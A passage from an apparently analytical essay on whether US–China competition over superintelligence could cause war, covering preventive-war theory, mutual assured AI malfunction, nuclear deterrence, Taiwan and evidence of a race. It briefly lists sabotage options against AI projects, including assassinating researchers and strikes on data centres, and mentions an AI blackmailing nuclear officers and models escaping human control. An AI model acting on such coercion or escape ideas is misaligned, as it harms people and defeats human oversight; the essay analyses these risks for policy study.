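B's growing power would not cause a war if B could bind itself to keep its promise. A smaller shift in power would also be less dangerous. If A still had a 45% chance of winning a later war, it could expect 305 from fighting then, and B would have to go on offering it at least that much. With the first year's 100, A could get 405 from peace, just enough to keep it from attacking. A would also rather submit than fight if war were destructive enough. If each side lost 600 by fighting, as it might in a nuclear war, A would expect −100 from attacking.

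*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Treaties and trade restrain a state partly because other countries can punish it for breaking its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to fear that punishment.

AI might also make promises easier to keep. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) But China would need to verify this training before the United States became dominant, and he doubts that American leaders would accept such a strict limit on themselves.

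### What raises or lowers the pressure to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied how these pressures might apply to AGI. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*:

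- **The expected shift in power.** The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring a large military advantage quickly and expect the first country to keep it. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up.
- **How well an attack would work.** Bombing a data centre achieves little if the rival has copies of its models elsewhere. An attack can also make the rival more determined. After the 1981 raid, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.
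- **What an attack would cost.** The United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq could not.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A state has less reason to attack if it expects to live tolerably beside a stronger rival, as Britain did when the United States overtook it. It has more reason if it expects invasion or endless demands.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might be able to use it to attack more effectively and limit retaliation, while a state without AGI would be attacking a stronger rival over a danger that might never arrive.

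This finding contradicts the common picture of a desperate laggard striking the leader. If American companies reach AGI first, the United States is more likely to attack Chinese data centres than China is to attack American ones, and the reverse is true if China gets there first. Laggards can still be dangerous, however. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot hope to compete.

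All four variables depend on what leaders believe. Clark points out that government advisers who persuade leaders that AGI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely. But according to Rendall and colleagues, complacency, which makes leaders less likely to attack, may also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time would be a long period in which nobody knew how close anyone was to AGI. She concludes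 that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness, and governments could be more open without going any faster.

Few leaders now seem to expect a sudden and permanent shift in power. Michael Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These beliefs make a preventive attack unlikely for now, but a dramatic advance by either country could change them quickly.

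### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack could help to keep the peace. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival race to superintelligence, because everyone would be in danger if the rival lost control of it, and the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

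Delaney's list of possible sabotage starts with cyberattacks on training runs and escalates through covert damage to cables and power lines, the assassination of researchers, and missile strikes on data centres. It ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent.

MAIM would be stable only if states could see enough of one another's AI projects to recognise a dangerous one, and could disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage it. Rival projects are probably easy to see at present because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Attacks would also have to stay limited. Building data centres far from cities and military bases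 would help, since an attack on them would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a wider war.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with China as the attacker, and gives his own estimate for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (about 60%).
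3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a six-month delay, so on his figures the chance of that delay is about 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17% of cases, China's attacks do serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. These cases are the most likely to end in a major war, though the United States might instead move its data centres underground and carry on. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a threat meant to prevent war could cause one.

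Critics doubt that MAIM's threat would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, argues that the threat is hard to believe because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. Mazarr repeats the main objections in his later essay.

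They also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side constantly threatens to do so.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against such criticism. Delaney, drawing on this reply, argues that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia, for example, does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, yet it is still cautious. He adds that an attacker could begin with small cyberattacks, which would signal how worried it was and leave time to negotiate. It also might not need to hit hundreds of targets, he says, since advanced computing remains concentrated in relatively few places.

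The answer about unclear lines is only partly convincing, because it is harder for a laboratory to prove that it has stopped an alarming experiment than for an aircraft to show that it has turned back after crossing a border. Delaney himself was sceptical earlier, when he contributed to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

The two camps also give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM works only if data centres are easy to attack. Burdette and Demelash want them dispersed, hardened and duplicated, so that nobody could gain much by attacking them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr combines resilience with promises of mutual restraint.

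The Cold War offers some support for both sides. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each felt safer if the other remained vulnerable. But they also protected their own weapons so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Well-protected data centres would probably make an attack less tempting once they were finished, but during construction a rival might see them as preparation for a secret rush to build superintelligence and conclude that it had to attack soon or lose the chance.

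### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear powers deter one another by being able to retaliate even after a surprise attack. They hide some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot destroy everything at once. AI could weaken this protection, or appear to, in several ways:

- **Finding hidden weapons.** AI could combine data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to track submarines and launchers.
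- **Missile defence.** Better tracking and interception could stop many of the missiles that survived a first strike.
- **Attacks on command systems.** Hackers might block launch orders, or feed false information to the people who give them.
- **Automated decisions.** A government might let AI decide when to launch, especially if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders first.
- **Shorter warning times.** An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and faster weapons and cyberattacks could leave leaders with only minutes to decide.

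A false alarm could start a war if AI controlled nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the report was wrong, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could deliberately mislead it. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to retaliate if the leadership had been killed, as a precedent for automation.

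Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AI to end nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried weapons almost simultaneously, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. It destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, it fails to destroy them all about once in ten attempts, and one surviving launcher could destroy a city.

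Even with effective missile defences, an attacker could still lose cities to retaliation. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of them and defences stopped 90% of the rest, about three would still get through and could destroy three cities, an outcome few American presidents would regard as a victory.

Fearon adds that the defender can respond even without AGI of its own. It can build decoys, choose routes at random, keep bombers in the air and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It can move submarines into large inland lakes, where enemy submarine-hunters could not follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. He compares smuggling bombs to smuggling drugs, which governments have never managed to stop.

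For the same reason, he doubts that AI would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's population is 2% of China's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous. If he is right, losing the race to AGI would be less disastrous than many people fear, and a preventive attack would be much harder to justify.

Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he admits. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues go further and suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon responds to such arguments that if AI could do literally anything, no policy would protect anyone, and racing to build it would make little sense because people could not trust even their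 own government with it. His case seems strong for the next few years, when any new weapon will still need factories and tests, and weaker for a mature superintelligence.

Some of the countermeasures would create new dangers. Missiles that needed no contact after launch would be safe from hackers, but nobody could call them back. Bombs hidden in a foreign city to deter war could explode by accident, or start a war if they were discovered.

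Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could cause a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would suffer harm of 100 if its enemy struck first, but only 70 if it struck first itself. Its leaders would do better to strike first only if they thought the enemy was more than 70% likely to attack. If they came to believe, even wrongly, that AI had made first strikes more effective, they might expect to suffer only 40 by going first, and the threshold would fall to 40%. The enemy's leaders could reason the same way, and each side's lower threshold would give the other more reason to expect an attack.

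Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but accepts that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a real danger. He therefore agrees with Rendall and colleagues that leaders in a crisis might act on the fear that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and disagrees with them mostly about whether it actually could.

Rendall and colleagues worry that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already crippled its forces, so both sides would expect to win. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, which makes the balance of power easier to misjudge. Fearon, by contrast, thinks cyberattacks could make war slightly less likely, because leaders who suspect their systems have been penetrated will hesitate to start anything complicated. Which effect is stronger depends on whether leaders suspect an intrusion.

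### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. China claims the island and has not ruled out using force to take it. Washington has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan but has long prepared for the possibility. The dispute is decades older than modern AI, but the Taiwanese company TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the Nvidia processors used to train leading American models.

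Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problem behind preventive war also arises when states bargain over something that will affect their future power, because whichever state gives way will be weaker in the next dispute. The bargaining over Czechoslovakia in 1938 was one example. Taiwan's chip factories would be another if computing power determines who reaches superintelligence first.

American export controls may make a war over Taiwan more likely. They have cut off most of China's access to Taiwan's best chips, which gives China less reason to keep the factories running. If the factories closed, American AI would probably suffer more than Chinese AI, and leaders in Beijing who feared American superintelligence might see that as an advantage of a blockade or invasion. The effect would not be immediate, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working. Capturing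 the factories would also gain China little, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. China would suffer enormous losses in trade as well, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for an invasion.

The effect of AI on the fighting itself is uncertain. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. But overall he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves as they advance and an army invading Taiwan would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea at the narrowest point.

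AI could still make a war over Taiwan more likely to become nuclear. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. If both governments came to believe that the outcome in Taiwan would determine who controlled superintelligence, both would accept a greater risk. Delaney notes that once they were fighting, attacks on data centres in either homeland would also seem much less extreme than they do in peacetime.

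### Whether nuclear war would be existential

Most research suggests that even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The main threat to people far from the explosions is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, and leave roughly three billion alive.

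The estimate depends on how much smoke rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the smoke would not rise that far. The number of deaths also depends on whether countries keep trading food and can switch to crops that tolerate the cold. A war between the United States and China would probably involve fewer weapons than one between the United States and Russia, unless Russia joined in.

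Ord thinks extinction is unlikely even in a severe nuclear winter, because places such as New Zealand would probably still be able to grow food. In The Precipice, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. This figure allows for the chance that no such war happens, so the risk given a full-scale war would be higher. Survivors would have libraries, tools and large amounts of metal already mined. But they would have less coal and oil within easy reach than the people who built the first industrial societies, and nobody has observed a recovery from a collapse on this scale.

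A war could also lead to an existential catastrophe indirectly. Governments fighting for survival might put untested AI in charge of weapons and factories, and suspend any safety rules they had. A limited war could leave one country dominant, with the means and a motive to prevent any rival from rising again. But a war that destroyed chip factories and data centres could delay superintelligence by years, and the survivors might agree to limits they had refused before. It is not known which of these effects would be larger, and studies that count only deaths from blast, radiation and famine omit all of them.

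## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

The case for racing assumes that the rival is already racing or soon will be. Many American politicians treat this as obvious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". But countries can compete hard in a technology without racing to dominate the world with it, as the United States and Japan did in electronics in the 1980s.

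### What would count as evidence of a race

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state whose main aim in AI was to reach AGI first would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and try to slow its rival's. A race in this strict sense also needs a finish line, which they take to be a decisive strategic advantage. They note that there is no race for GDP, because no level of income ends the contest. An article in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line either, since countries keep accumulating dangerous military capabilities. Governments could still race towards a finish line that they wrongly believed existed.

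Outsiders cannot directly observe a government's main aim, but the American atomic bomb project shows what a state-run race can look like. The government spent about $2 billion, put scientists and factories under one command, and kept the work secret. Physicists in the United States also stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their silence and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Similar evidence today would include leaders' stated aims, heavy state spending, government control of computing power, secrecy, and limits on researchers' travel and publishing.

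Evidence that a country is racing is stronger if a country that was not racing would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a country is racing. If the country then builds huge data centres, as 90% of racing countries and 70% of others would, the chance rises only to about 24%. If it instead forces its leading companies into one secret project, as half of racing countries and only 2% of others would, the chance rises to about 86%.

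### What the two governments say they want

President Trump often describes AI as a contest with a winner. In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The first line of his 2025 AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

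Trump's advisers have mostly treated winning the AI race as a matter of market share rather than superintelligence, which makes it closer to ordinary competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, who defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The Biden administration came closer to racing for superintelligence. Some of its senior officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first, and they used chip controls to slow China down. But Biden also imposed safety reporting on American developers, which suggests that speed was not his administration's only concern.

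American government documents that mention superintelligence have become harder to interpret, because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The new term may now refer to ordinary AI, such as software that sorts tax forms. Three days before the order, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

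China's published plans put much less emphasis on AGI. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its priorities are to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that the publication Transformer interprets as cautious. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all general-purpose technologies.

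Chinese leaders do want their country to lead in AI, however. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to gain the advantage in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also notes that Beijing makes policy behind closed doors, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and rule changes. A government with a secret superintelligence programme might publish the same plans, so spending, chips and the treatment of researchers are more useful evidence than official language.

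### Money, computing power and secrecy

Neither government is known to be running anything like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in his November 2025 order launching it, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, using government data and supercomputers. Private companies pay for most American AI development. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had raised only about $2 billion in total by early 2026.

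The Chinese state spends more openly on the AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a January 2025 announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years. The bank intended the money for the whole industry, including robotics, and a government that wanted economic growth would have good reason to spend that much.

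Estimates of China's computing power differ widely. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese government research institute that puts China's share at 39% and the United States' at 31%. The two estimates probably count different chips and owners. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more than they own. But in judging whether the two countries are racing, who directs the computing power matters more than how much there is. Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. In the United States, a handful of companies have most of the computing power and use it to compete with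 one another.

How openly AI companies release their models is weak evidence of their governments' aims. A state that expected AI to bring world domination would be foolish to give away its best models, and China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, celebrated it as the largest open model in the world. But the need to win customers explains much of China's openness, and Chinese companies could publish today's models and keep later ones to themselves. The leading American companies are more secretive, in large part because they fear competitors.

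The clearest Chinese restriction is on travel. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 2025 Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A government that was racing would probably do this, but so would one that only feared spying or arrests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote later that year that researchers were still moving between countries and leading laboratories. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

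Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supported the idea that it was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues agree, citing the technology analyst Paul Triolo among others, but note that they are judging only China's public behaviour. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling powerful chips to China.

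### What the companies want

The case that China is racing to superintelligence, or soon will be, is stronger for its companies than for the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Some Chinese developers also talk openly about AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

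According to the post, Chinese companies seem increasingly to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company that built a system able to train its own successors might still start an intelligence explosion, even if its managers didn't believe in one.

Chinese developers' approaches also vary more than those of American companies. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and he and Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics rather than scale. This is partly because they lack chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. If shortages explain their restraint, they might behave more like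 American companies once they had as many chips.

American companies are much closer to a race in the strict sense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all aim to build AGI or something similar, and their leaders have predicted that it will come within years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. This does not show that the companies have stopped racing, because executives can want everyone to slow down and still hurry until others do.

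A company's ambition to build superintelligence becomes a national race only if the state adopts it. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up a Manhattan Project for AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters at the time that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the American armed forces. The proposal is good evidence that some influential Americans want a state race, but poor evidence about whether China is racing.

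Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the more careful prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will eventually "wake up" to AGI and then make an enormous effort. China's present plans cannot disprove this, because the prediction is about what Chinese leaders would do if they changed their minds. The best evidence on whether they are is how officials and scholars have begun to describe superintelligence.

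### How China describes the danger

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. A LessWrong post reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

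The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay calls for safety red lines and permanent human control, but not for a slowdown, and suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive matters such as weather warnings and public health. It may express the journal's own view rather than a new policy, and some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of progress. But eleven days later Qiushi's website republished the section containing the warning as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

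Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for treating AI as a weapon and a security matter, imposing repeated export controls, and forming exclusive groups outside the United Nations. In this account, great powers therefore no longer trust one another enough to assess AI risks together or limit military AI. Most Chinese readers would understand that the United States is the main target.

Others put more of the blame on American development. In a People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) interview, Peng Fei, a commentator for the Party newspaper, said that some developed countries had "floored the accelerator" on superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, replied that an AI arms race would do incalculable harm. He said that technologically advanced countries had a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly and let the risks spill over to everyone else, and that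 it was better to go a little slower. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Writing for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (张, 2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs better AI governance"), cites Anthropic's Mythos as a source of alarm because it could find unknown flaws in common software and write attacks that exploit them.

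Chinese officials also have domestic reasons to worry about AI. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatened Party rule and needed tighter control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a Chinese government safety framework warns that AI development may begin to accelerate itself.

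Some Chinese scholars distrust the American framing of the problem. Dong (2025), of Tsinghua University, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries now compete to define AI risk. She says the American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), two Shanghai scholars, Su (苏) and Jia (贾) (2025), reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because they think these exaggerate how similar the technologies are and leave out every country except the two superpowers.

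The Qiushi essay weakens the view, suggested by Transformer's spring 2026 account, that Chinese leaders see AI only as a new kind of electricity. Fearing an intelligence explosion and racing to start one both require taking the possibility seriously, but so far the published Chinese discussion has been about the fear.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He developed the argument in *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a fourth co-author. The fourth co-author's article for Transformer draws heavily on the paper.

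The article traces the story through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it to support every policy the company wanted.

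Fear of China can be used to justify opposite policies. At an event covered by Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Each position suited the speaker's company, since Amodei's Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and AMD sells chips. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

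None of this proves that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from a true claim, and some of the people who make this one clearly believe it. The critics have interests too. Hyams, who calls the argument for racing China a "self-serving con", sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI rules. Transformer's main funder also paid for two of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy on China. Motives are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and the public evidence for the claim about the Chinese state is weak.

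### The security dilemma and the missile gap

Two countries can end up in a race that neither wanted. If one arms itself purely for protection, the other may feel less safe and arm in response, and the first will then see its fears confirmed. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for the two purposes look alike. AI fits the second condition well, because a data centre that trains models to design medicines can also train models to break into military networks, and satellite photographs will not show which kind it is training.

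Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes an escalating cycle in which American technology controls, meant to protect the US lead, make China feel cornered and look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly including over Taiwan. American officials can then cite that pressure as proof that the controls were necessary.

Threat inflation, meaning the exaggeration of a foreign danger, makes the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in tougher policies overstated what a rival could do. The best-known Cold War example is the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that alarmed Americans after 1957. The columnist Joseph Alsop published a forecast in 1958, and intelligence agencies revised their estimates as evidence came in:

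| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Alsop's forecast, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The US Air Force, which operated the American missiles and wanted more, usually gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and photographs from spy satellites disproved it the following year.

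The Americans nevertheless went on to build about 1,000 land-based missiles. The Soviet Union, which was then far behind, built more than 1,500 by the early 1970s. The false alarm was probably only part of the cause of the Soviet build-up, because the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also contributed. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that American intelligence had also made the opposite mistake during those years, repeatedly underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

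The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Outsiders can download and test many of China's best AI models, so they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 250 about what those models can do. They are much more likely to be wrong about what Chinese leaders intend and about any models that Chinese companies keep secret.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

The worry that race rhetoric could be self-fulfilling predates ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that it could encourage corner-cutting and raise the risk of conflict even before a real race began. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if the United States races, Chinese leaders may come to believe that they must race too or be dominated, and that mutual restraint is no longer possible.

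Advocates of caution plausibly lose arguments at home when the other side announces that it intends to win. There is a little direct evidence of this, from a single remark made at a meeting of international experts in Shanghai in July 2025, when Trump published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

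However, the critics' own findings limit the claim. If China was still not racing in 2026, years of American race talk and several rounds of chip controls had not been enough to make it start. Beijing also wanted to lead in AI before the controls began. An American race could speed up Chinese AI even without changing Chinese leaders' views, since Chinese companies learn from American models and copy some of their abilities.

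*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing often say China would race whatever the United States did. Some add that waiting for proof that China is racing would mean finding out too late. A crash programme run by the Chinese state would probably leave traces, such as bulk purchases of chips, new power lines, or well-known researchers who suddenly stopped publishing. But if the decisive advance were a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre, it might leave few traces.

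How much evidence a government should demand before racing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing against a rival that is not racing does harm of 10, and holding back while the rival races does harm of 30. Racing is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 25%, which is far short of proof. If better intelligence and prepared plans would let the government respond sooner and halve the harm of holding back, to 15, the threshold rises to 40%. Preparing to respond can therefore substitute for racing, provided the rival does not mistake the preparations for the start of a race.

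This argument for acting early is stronger for China than for the United States. The United States is ahead and has far more chips, so it would still have time to respond if it discovered a few months late that China was racing. China would have less time. It also has more evidence that its rival is already racing, including an American president who says that the winner of AI wins, and American companies that openly aim for AGI and keep their best models closed.

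## How researchers estimate these risks

To weigh one mistake against another, a government would need to know how much a rival's development path changes the chance of an existential catastrophe. Researchers have published many estimates of the total risk from AI but almost none of that change.

### What needs estimating

A rival's AI development changes the risk of catastrophe by the difference between the probability if the rival stays on its present path and the probability if it takes some other path. An estimate of the total risk from AI is not enough to work out this difference. Suppose the total is 10%. China's AI programme adds one percentage point if the risk without it would be 9%, and six if the risk would be 4%. The programme could even lower the risk by one point, if the risk without it would be 11% because a United States without rivals would be more likely to seize permanent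 control of the world.

Researchers also have to specify the alternative path, because each one would change the risk by a different amount. China is unlikely to abandon AI altogether, but it might stop publishing model weights, test its models as thoroughly as the best American companies do, or reach the same capabilities a year later.

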